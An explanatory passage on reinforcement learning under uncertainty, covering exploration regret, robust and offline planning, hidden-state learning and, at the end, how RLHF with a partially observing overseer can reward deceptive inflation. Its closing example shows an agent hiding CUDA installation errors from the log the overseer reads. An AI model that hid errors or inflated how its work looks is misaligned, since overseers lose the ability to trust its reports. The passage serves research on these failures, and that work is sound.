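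The guarantee takes a very long time to become informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T steps can't exceed T. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 125 million steps. One reason is that UCRL2 is slow to rule models out. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) gives the formula for the margin by which a plausible model's probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies, summed over all next states. With 2 states, 2 actions and the same δ, an action that the agent has tried 100 times by step 10,000 has a margin of 1.95. The largest possible difference is 2, so UCRL2 has ruled out almost no models for that action. If the agent had tried the action 5,000 times by the same step, the margin would be 0.28.

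No algorithm can do much better on every problem. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an environment where its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), or about 7 in the example. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, report an algorithm that closes this gap up to logarithms. Some problems can also be much easier than the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* shows that UCRL2's regret need not grow with the number of states in the processes it studies, where the state moves up or down by one, like the length of a queue.

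### Planning to learn

Suppose an agent clears blockages in a pump by remote command and always sees whether the command worked. The old command succeeds 60% of the time. A software update adds a new command that has never been tried, and the agent treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for it. An optimistic agent would try the new command at once, because a rate of 100% is still plausible. Whether that is the right choice depends on how many blockages are left to clear.

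The agent can calculate this if it includes its own future learning in the plan. In a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, the subject of *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), the state includes both the situation outside the agent and the agent's evidence, which here is the number of times the new command has succeeded and failed. As with the pump record, a uniform prior gives the command a probability of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) of working next time after s successes and f failures. The agent therefore knows the probability of moving from one set of counts to the next, even though it doesn't know the command's true success rate. As *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains, the agent can then in principle solve the problem like any other MDP with a known model.

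It works backwards from the last use, a method that Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, introduce with a worker who must decide whether to accept a job or wait for a better offer. Suppose three uses are left. The old command alone would give 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 successes on average. If the agent tries the new command first, there are two cases:

- It works, with probability 1/2. Its chance of working again is now 2/3, so the agent uses it again. If it works a second time, its chance rises to 3/4 and the agent keeps it for the last use. If it fails, the agent goes back to the old command. The last two uses give 2/3 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367 successes.
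- It fails, with probability 1/2. Its chance of working falls to 1/3, so the agent uses the old command twice, for 1.2 successes.

The average is ½ × (1 + 1.367) + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than the old command's 1.8, so the agent should keep using that command. With four uses left, the same method gives 2.067 further successes after a first success and 1.8 after a first failure. Trying the new command first averages ½ × (1 + 2.067) + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433 successes, more than the old command's 2.4.

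| Uses left | Old command only | New command first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

On the first trial of the new command, the agent always gives up 0.1 successes on average, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. What it learns adds an average of 0.083 successes if two uses remain afterwards and 0.133 if three remain. With three uses left in total, the agent should therefore not try the new command, even though it will never find out how good that command is. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that the best exploration removes only the uncertainty that prevents higher future returns. UCRL2 can't calculate whether a trial is worthwhile in this way because it isn't given the number of steps left.

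Whether the agent should try the new command also depends on its prior. If it begins as though it had already seen the command succeed once and fail once, its first estimate is still 50%, but very high success rates are less probable. Trying the command with four uses left is then worth only 2.343, so the agent doesn't try it. Data can eventually correct a prior like this, but not one that rules out the true success rate.

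Exact calculation is infeasible for larger problems. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of combinations of state and evidence grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that searches by simulation instead, much as POMCP does for hidden states. The method avoids much computation by not updating the agent's beliefs during each simulated run, and it still converges to the best policy given unlimited samples.

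### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a failed command has lost the agent only one success. Now suppose that a failure of the new command burns out the motor, so that nothing works afterwards. If the agent tries the new command first with four uses left, it has a one-half chance of getting no more successes. If the command works, the agent should use the old one for the next two uses and the new one only for the last, when no later uses remain for a failure to ruin. That gives an average of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.667 = 1.867 further successes. Trying the new command first therefore gives an average of ½ × (1 + 1.867) = 1.43 successes, compared with 2.4 for the old command alone.

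Having more uses left no longer helps. If the agent tries the new command first with n uses left, it ends up with nothing half the time and otherwise gets at most n successes. This is worth at most 0.5n, while the old command is worth 0.6n, so the agent should never try the new command first, even though it might be perfect.

The agent gets this right only because its model includes the burnt-out motor. An agent that has to learn from experience which actions are fatal is in a much worse position. Suppose the new command either always works or destroys the pump on the first attempt, and using the old command doesn't reveal which. Over T uses, compared with the best policy, never trying the new command loses 0.4T if it works, and trying it at once loses 0.6T if it destroys the pump. The best compromise is to try it at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise never, which loses 0.24T on average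 in either case. This loss, called regret, grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per step never shrinks.

UCRL2's guarantee doesn't contradict this, because it applies only when the diameter D is finite. No policy leads from a burnt-out pump back to a working one, so here D is infinite. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for any interesting regret bound. Exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the environment, and the learner must be able to get out, which can take up to D steps on average.

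An infinite diameter makes learning harder even when no action is fatal. An agent that has never reached a state can't tell whether the state is unreachable or only very hard to reach. In an example in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the best possible average reward is 1 if a rare transition can happen and 1/2 if it can't, and the best action differs between the two cases. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite.

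Kearns and Singh faced a related problem with discounted returns. Discounting gives the most weight to early rewards, so a learner can never make up for its "youthful mistakes". They therefore require only that the agent eventually have a nearly optimal policy *from the state it is in at that point*. An agent that had broken nine of a plant's ten pumps could meet this standard by running the last one almost optimally.

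A fatal action does no lasting harm in a simulator because someone can restart the simulator. Kearns and Singh mention earlier work by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter that let the learner reset, which makes learning easier. A real plant can't be reset, so the agent must learn which actions are fatal from something other than its own trials, such as a manual, a simulation, or an engineer who has to approve any command it hasn't used before.

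### Planning against the worst plausible model

An agent that can't risk experimenting can prepare for the possibility that its model is wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, note that the best policy may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often far from accurate in practice. In a *robust MDP*, the agent has a set of plausible transition models, called the *uncertainty set*, and chooses the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set. This extends maxmin expected utility to a series of choices.

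The two failures in the 20-day pump log give a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.317 for the daily failure rate f, the same interval as for two faulty pumps in 20. Suppose a sound pump earns 1 per day until it breaks permanently, with γ = 0.9. The pump is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − f)), which is 5.3 at the estimated rate of 0.1, 9.0 at the lower end of the interval and 2.6 at the upper end. If the plant could instead sign a rental contract worth 4, an agent that trusted the estimate would run the pump, while a robust agent would rent.

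Robust planning and optimism can start from the same set of models. UCRL2 plans for the best model in the set, while a robust agent plans for the worst. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, notes that all his results also hold for the optimistic problem if the minimum is replaced with a maximum. The choice between robustness and optimism depends on what happens after an error. An optimistic agent learns from its mistakes if it survives them and can change its policy.

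Iyengar showed that the agent can solve a robust MDP with an equation much like the ordinary one:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Here P(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state after action a in state s. For sets based on confidence regions, solving the equation takes only modestly more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. But the equation is valid only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that any plausible probabilities for one state and action can be combined with any plausible probabilities for another, as if an opponent could pick the worst separately for each pair. Iyengar took the idea from Epstein and Schneider's work in economics and warned that it is "not always appropriate".

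Rectangularity can make an agent far too cautious, because it discards what the agent knows about how the unknowns are connected. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other always leads to a bad state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit to either state, the agent returns to the start.

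The agent should toss a coin the first time and then do whatever it has learned is right. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29. But the guarantee depends on which models are in the set:

| Models in the uncertainty set | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Exactly one action leads to the good state | 4.29 |
| The same, plus every mixture of the two models | 2.37 |
| Each action has its own separate set | 0 |

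The second row includes a model in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing useful to learn. In the third row's worst model, both actions lead to the bad state, although the agent knows that this can't happen. If there were a third action that always gave a reward of 0.1, a robust agent with separate sets would choose it every time and earn 0.47. It would never try the other two actions, although trying one of them once would have shown it how to earn 1 on every visit.

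Rectangularity also makes the agent plan as if every true value lay at the unfavourable end of its interval. If the agent has 20 independent estimates, each with a 95% interval, the probability that all 20 true values lie at or beyond that end is about 10⁻³². Yet the intervals are also not cautious enough, because the chance that all of them contain the true values is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would need intervals of about 99.7% each, which would make the worst case it plans for more extreme.

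Researchers have tried to loosen the assumption. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses *s-rectangular* sets, which may link the actions within a state but not one state with another. An agent can still find a best policy that depends only on the current state, but it may have to choose its actions at random. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the problem is strongly NP-hard without any form of rectangularity, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may then have to depend on the agent's whole history, and that a policy that is best from one starting point may not be best when the starting point is random. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still treats the non-rectangular problem as worth solving,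 since non-rectangular sets can be narrower and less conservative, but it gets a weaker regret bound for them.

### Learning from a fixed record

Planning agents often overestimate the option they choose, and this error is more serious when they learn offline, from a fixed record. Suppose the record includes an old pump setting that worked 600 times in 1,000 and 20 new settings that the operators tried twice each, and that every new setting really works half the time. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one new setting worked both times. An agent that trusts observed proportions will choose one of those, expecting it to work every time, and will do worse than with the old setting. The error is almost certain when there are many rarely tried options, because the agent picks whichever was luckiest.

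An agent still collecting data would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't. This is the main argument for *pessimism*, which means valuing an action less when there is less data about it. For example, the agent could value each setting at the lower end of a 95% interval for its success rate. The old setting then gets 0.57 and a new one that worked in both of its trials gets 0.16, so the agent keeps the old setting. A robust MDP can apply the same idea to a whole transition model. Grand-Clément suggests making the uncertainty set wider for transitions that appear less often in the data.

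Kearns and Singh's partial model, in which unknown states give no reward and the agent can't leave them, is a simple version of this idea. If rewards are never negative, a policy's value in an accurate model of this kind can't be higher than its real value, since the real unknown states might give some reward. In *MOReL* (2020), Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues later based an offline method on a similar model that penalizes unknown states.

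Pessimism also keeps the agent close to what the operators did, where its model is most reliable. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma, for models whose accuracy is known only on the recorded data. The bound on the error in a policy's predicted value has one term for the model's error on those data and another for how much the policy differs from the one that produced them. A model that fits the recorded data almost perfectly may therefore still make poor predictions about a very different policy.

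However, pessimism isn't always the better rule. If one of the 20 new settings did work every time, the pessimistic agent would miss it. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Chenjun Xiao, Yifan Wu and colleagues found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules for a simple offline choice among several options all have the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant. They could justify pessimism only with a different criterion, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best achievable value in each problem.

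Pessimism also can't make up for a record that leaves out the best policy. If operators replaced every pump at 5,000 hours, a pessimistic agent that learns from their log will do so too, and its own runs will add no data on pumps kept in service longer.

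## What changes when the state is hidden and the model is unknown?

An agent running a new make of pump in a sealed casing can't see the seal and doesn't know how quickly such seals crack. In principle, one method can handle both problems by treating the unknown model as another hidden fact. But the method needs a list of possible models that includes the right one, and in the worst case no method learns fast enough to be useful.

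### An unknown model as part of the state

The engineer with the three unlabelled switches made the problem a POMDP by adding the wiring to the state. The same step works for any MDP whose transition model is unknown. Suppose the agent sees the state s and has a probability for each candidate model M. The new state is the pair (M, s), and its transition model is

T′((M, s), a, (M′, s′)) = T_M(s, a, s′) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise.

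The first part of the state, the model M, never changes, and the agent observes only the second part, s. Everything else about this POMDP is known. After each transition, the agent multiplies the probability of every candidate M by T_M(s, a, s′) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is the ordinary belief update. Exploration then needs no separate theory, because the value of trying an unfamiliar command, like that of testing a pump, is how much the information improves later choices.

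If s is also hidden, the agent keeps a belief over both s and M, and each candidate M includes an observation model as well as a transition model. This is difficult because a crack rate can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are too many candidates to list.

### Counting events that nobody sees

When the agent can see the state, a Bayes-adaptive MDP uses counts of past transitions to track what the agent has learned about the unknown model. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extends this to hidden states. Its state is (s, φ, ψ), where s is the hidden state, φ counts how often each action has led from one state to another, and ψ counts how often each observation has followed each action and state. The agent estimates each probability as a proportion of these counts. After every step, one count in φ and one in ψ go up by 1, but the agent doesn't know which ones because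 it didn't see the transition. It therefore keeps a belief over the counts as well as over the state.

For example, suppose the agent's prior is equivalent to having seen one of four new seals crack within a month of use. It runs a new pump for a month, and the test that is right 85% of the time returns "faulty". The probability that the seal has cracked is 0.25 × 0.85 / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.65. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.65 to two cracks in five seals and 0.35 to one in five, which raises its estimated crack rate from 0.25 to 0.33. If it had opened the casing and found a crack, the estimate would have risen to 0.40.

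The belief soon grows too large to manage. Ross and colleagues proved that after t steps it can contain up to |S|^(t+1) combinations of state and counts, where |S| is the number of states. With two states and 20 steps, that is about 2.1 million. They therefore tested keeping only a few combinations on the tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent initially estimated that its hearing was right 62.5% of the time, when the true figure was 85%. Over 100 rounds, its model and its average return both improved, even when it kept only the two most probable combinations. An agent that drew its combinations at random needed 64 to improve.

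An agent can learn how accurate its hearing is without ever seeing the tiger, because all the readings in a round are about the same tiger. Two readings agree 74.5% of the time if each is 85% accurate, but only 53.1% if each is 62.5% accurate.

Later researchers tried to make the approach practical. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) reports that earlier methods could handle only a handful of unknown parameters, and reduces their number by exploiting the problem's structure. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adapts the planner POMCP so that each simulation starts from a sampled model as well as a sampled state. *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) replaces part of the table of counts with neural networks.

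Language-model agents can attempt the same job without calculating any of these beliefs. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) instructed a model to run small experiments before planning. In one task, a robot arm missed every commanded position by the same unknown amount. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 6% for the best earlier method. The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points matches this one comparison. With GPT-4o, the success rates on the same task were 22% for the new method and 12% for the best earlier one. Across all six tasks with altered conditions, the new method averaged 53% with Gemini and 40% with GPT-4o, compared with 25% and 29% for the best earlier method on each task. But when GPT-4o had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing what was in its inventory,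 the new method succeeded in 26% of trials and an older one in 50%. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current agents can experiment.

### New situations after limited training

Even a fully observable problem can contain a hidden state for an agent that has finished training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can read a map, which always shows where they are, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so looking through windows is the worse choice there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows.

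The map determines where the otters are, but the robot can't tell from its training which rule for reading maps is correct, because many rules fit the training zoos and give different answers for the new one. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct rule as a hidden part of the state and call the result an *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode begins with one MDP drawn from the agent's beliefs after training, and the agent acts in it without knowing which one it is.

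In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost 1 point for each wrong answer and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right or had made 20 guesses. In an MDP, the agent can do best by giving one fixed answer to each picture, and a standard algorithm learned to do this from 10,000 training pictures. When its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer until it ran out of guesses. If such an agent names 90% of new pictures correctly on its first guess, it loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points per picture. An agent that tries its second choice next would lose only 0.1 points on average if that second choice were always right.

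The second agent needs to remember what it has tried. If it has no memory, its best policy is to choose labels at random, each with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. If its beliefs in two labels are 0.9 and 0.1, it should choose the less likely one a quarter of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues turned this into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. They trained on 200 levels of each of four video games from the Procgen collection and tested on new levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard algorithm, on three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse after training than the random policy it started from, but LEEP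 did not.

Four policies are a crude approximation of everything the agent might believe, as the paper acknowledges, and they have no memory, so they can't rule out answers one by one. The experiments also used games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), Ev Zisselman, Itai Lavie and colleagues extended the idea with an agent that explores whenever its separately trained policies disagree. They reported success on 83% of new mazes and 74% of new levels of Heist, another of the four games, again after training on 200 levels.

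### When the prior leaves out the truth

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected return at test time, provided that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. The reduction depends on a condition of this kind. In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Ross, Pineau and colleagues explain that the agent's beliefs normally converge on the true parameters if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them.

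If an agent's prior excludes the true model, more data can make the agent more certain of a false one. Suppose its prior allows only two fault rates, 2% and 25%, with equal probability, and the true rate is 12%. Inspectors open 100 pumps and find 12 faulty. These data are about 870 times as probable under a rate of 25% as under 2%, so the agent becomes almost certain of 25%, and further inspections will not correct it. It values running a pump at −5 and so replaces every pump, which is worth 2, although running one is worth 2.8 at the true rate.

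An easy remedy here is to start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The agent would now estimate 13/102, or 12.7%, and run the pumps. But Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that no such remedy exists for an agent in the physical world. The world is much more complex than the agent, so a family of models that contained an exact description of the world would be far too large to use.

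### Beliefs that prevent learning

A Bayesian agent can fail even if its prior includes the true environment. *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build it, because its choices are not computable, but researchers have used it as an ideal of what a Bayesian agent could achieve. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI may never learn to act well if it starts with an unlucky prior.

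A *dogmatic prior* can be built around any computable policy π. It gives a large share of the probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but never gives reward again once the agent departs from π. While the agent follows π, this environment and the normal one predict exactly the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative probabilities.

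If policy values range from 0 to 1 and the prior makes the punishing environment ten times as probable as the normal mixture, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 10/11. Departing from π is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent will follow π as long as π seems to be worth more than that. If π predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, the agent will keep scoring one third, while guessing by coin toss would score one half on average.

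The agent is coherent throughout and correctly learns the value of what it does, but it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter identify an exception. In MDPs where the agent can always return to every state, a Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the distant future does learn to act optimally.

Adding exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that model were true. But sometimes the agent is right to expect punishment. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring version of AIXI must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that explores regardless will eventually try a new command that might burn out its motor.

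### Sets of distributions instead of one

Appel and Kosoy do not require an exact model. For each action a, a hypothesis M gives a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent may observe, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The actual distribution can be any member of the set, and it can change each time depending on everything that has happened so far. As in maxmin expected utility, the value of an action under M, written f_M(a), is its lowest expected reward over the set. This resembles a robust MDP, but the agent starts with many such sets and must learn which describe its environment.

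Suppose one hypothesis is that the pumps' fault rate never exceeds 10%, and another is that it never exceeds 5%. Neither specifies how the rate varies below its limit. Running a pump is worth at least 4 under the first and at least 7 under the second. If the rate really moves between 1% and 5% for reasons too complicated for the agent to model, both hypotheses are true. An agent that learns well will then average nearly 7 or more without ever finding a model that predicts the faults.

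Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guaranteed value:

regret = T × max over a of f_M(a) − expected total reward over T rounds.

The paper requires regret to be small in every environment that fits M. This standard is weaker than comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight, which the paper avoids because it can cause regret that grows exponentially with episode length. For robust MDPs with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, the paper proves a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithms. For large T, this improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3), but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

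The approach comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy and Appel began to publish as a series of essays in 2020. The theory also changes how an agent updates. In the earlier example with Ellsberg's urn, a cautious agent exchanged "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", then wanted its first bet back when it learned that the ball was not yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts what it would have won on yellow. If the urn has b black balls, the agent scores black at b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3, whatever b is. It scores red at 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which may be as low as 1/3, so it keeps its bet on black. This makes its choices consistent over time, but only because payoffs it can no longer receive still affect them.

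A Bayesian can reply that choosing the sets is as arbitrary as choosing a prior. A set wide enough to certainly contain the truth may guarantee almost nothing. For example, if the fault rate can be anything up to 100%, the agent should replace every pump. A Bayesian agent doesn't need the exact truth either, because by the simulation lemma, a model that is nearly right at every step gives nearly the right values. Appel and Kosoy answer that realistic approximations are often accurate in some situations and inaccurate in others.

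A household robot, for example, can predict fairly well how a cup will move but not how people will react to the robot. A set of possible transition models seems better suited to the people, who may change their behaviour in response to the robot, and a prior over models seems better suited to the cup. For pumps whose faults recur at a steady rate, a wide prior and a check on its predictions would probably be enough.

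### Models that predict the same observations

A hidden state can also make two models impossible to tell apart, even when the prior includes the true one. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem doesn't know whether its hearing is right 85% of the time or wrong 85% of the time. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so under both models half of all first readings are "left", and two readings agree 74.5% of the time. The agent can't learn which model is true by listening, but it should open opposite doors under the two models. The agent in the 2007 experiment avoided this problem because its prior already favoured hearing that was more often right than wrong.

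Ross and colleagues note that when several models fit the data equally well, the agent may be unable to identify the true one, but can use any of them to predict observations. Whether it can also use any of them to choose actions depends on the rewards. If the agent sees its reward after opening a door, one attempt gives strong evidence about which model is right. But if the reward depends on the tiger and the agent never sees that reward, the two models will always fit the data equally well.

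### How many trials learning takes

Even when the agent can distinguish the models from its observations, it may need far too many observations to do so. For example, a lock might open only after 30 correct presses in a row, each on one of two buttons. If a light shows after each press whether the sequence is still correct, the agent learns at least one correct press from every failed attempt, so it needs at most 31 attempts. If the lock shows nothing until the end, the agent may have to try all 2³⁰ sequences, which is more than a billion. This number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses.

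Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that rule out such locks. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020), Chi Jin, Sham Kakade and colleagues require that different beliefs about the state always predict different frequencies of observations. They measure the size of this difference with α, the smallest singular value of the table of observation probabilities. For a pump test that is right with probability q, α is |2q − 1|, or 0.7 at 85% accuracy. Two agents whose estimates of the probability of a fault differ by 0.2 then differ by 0.14 in the probability they give to a "faulty" result. At 50% accuracy, α is 0 and the test gives no information. If α is above zero, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with 1/α, the episode length, and the numbers of states, actions and observations.

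This condition fails whenever there are more states than observations. Suppose good, worn and cracked seals pass a test with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A batch of worn seals then passes as often as a batch that is half good and half cracked. Testing each pump twice can distinguish the batches, because 25% of the worn seals pass both tests, compared with 41% of the mixed batch. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Qinghua Liu, Alan Chung and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to problems where it takes several observations to reveal the state. The number of trials may still grow exponentially with the number of observations required, but not with the length of the episode.

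Both papers assume that the reward depends on what the agent observes, so confusing models that differ only in unobservable ways does no harm. They measure learning by the number of trials, not computing time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), by Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi, gives an algorithm that also limits computation under a similar condition, although its running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023), Fan Chen, Huan Wang and colleagues proved that when it takes several observations together to reveal the state, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T when one observation is enough.

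Sometimes the agent sees the state only when it is too late to act on it. In *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023), Jonathan Lee, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues show that learning is efficient if the agent sees the hidden states after each episode. A plant could get this information by dismantling every pump it retires and recording the condition of the seal.

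### Predictions in place of hidden states

Another option is to leave out the hidden state and describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations, as Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh did in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction of every other test.

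For the pump, if the next result is "faulty" with probability q, the next two results are both "faulty" with probability q − 0.1275. At a fault probability of 0.2, for instance, q is 0.29 and the probability of two "faulty" results is 0.1625. An engineer could find this formula from test records alone, because it doesn't include the state of the seal. Littman and colleagues proved that any POMDP with n hidden states has a representation of this kind with at most n tests, in which every other prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests.

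The two models of the tiger's hearing make the same predictions about every sequence of readings, so in this representation they become one, and the agent no longer faces a choice between them that it could never have settled by listening. However, it still has to discover which tests to use, and it can value only outcomes that appear in its observations. The plant's owner may care whether a pump is leaking oil into the water supply, but if no instrument responds to the oil, a predictive state built from the instrument readings contains no information about the leak.

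## What does training on human feedback reward when the human sees only part of the work?

Suppose an AI agent can see that a pump is leaking oil, but the person who scores its work cannot. The agent has all the information it needs to do the job well, but the scores may teach it to do something else. The *overseer*, the human who judges an AI system's work, often sees less than the agent does, because agents run long sequences of commands and people read only some of the results.

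### Learning a return function from comparisons

Designers can't easily write down a reward function for a task such as being a helpful assistant, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) they learn one from people's judgements. An overseer compares two runs of the system and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate the return of each run, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to get a high estimated return. Developers have used RLHF or its variants to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

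The program needs a model of how the overseer chooses. The usual one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that better runs win more often but not always. If G(τ) is the return of a run τ (tau), the overseer prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])).

The number β measures how consistently the overseer picks the better run. With β = 1 and returns of 3 and 1, the overseer picks the better run about 88% of the time. Returns of 103 and 101 give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the returns.

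The program can also use the formula in reverse. If the overseer picks τ₁ 88% of the time, the difference in returns is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With enough choices, the program can work out every return up to a constant added to all of them, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2023 for an overseer who sees all of both runs.

### The return as it looks to the overseer

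Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption. In their model the AI system sees the state, but the overseer sees only an observation O(τ) of each run, such as a log file. The overseer then forms a belief B(τ′ | o), which gives the probability of each run τ′ that might have produced the observation o, and judges the run by its average return under that belief:

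G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′), summed over all runs τ′.

This is the *apparent return*. The overseer's choices follow the same formula as before, with G_obs in place of G. But the training program is designed as if the overseer saw everything, so the differences in return it infers from the choices are differences in apparent return. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average apparent return of a policy π, instead of J(π), the average true return that the designer wanted to maximise.

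Two runs that leave the same log have the same apparent return, however different the runs were. This can happen even when the overseer makes no mistake, because their belief may be the best anyone could form from the log.

### Overestimation and underestimation

The overseer can misjudge a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

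E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)).

The paper averages each error over a policy's runs and compares the trained policy with the one that has the highest true return. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than that best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. In overjustification, the system gives the overseer accurate information but gives up too much true return to do so. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

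The paper's main theorem applies when a given state always produces the same observation. If the trained policy maximizes the apparent return but not the true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that maximizes the true return but not the apparent return.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero in any run, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

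J_obs(π) = J(π) + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy and a lower J. Its average overestimation minus its average underestimation must therefore be larger, so its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both. Higher overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) likewise states that a worse policy can look best only if the evaluation error in its favour makes up for the true return it loses.

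The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't predict how often training goes wrong or how much is lost. A policy can be "deceptive" in this sense without any plan to mislead, because training kept whatever behaviour scored well. An overseer can't test for the problem by asking whether the system is worse than it looks, because Lang and colleagues give examples in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which a poor policy looks worse than it is.

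### Hidden errors

In the paper's first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The overseer reads only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally so that any error appears in the log, or install it with an added instruction that discards error messages.

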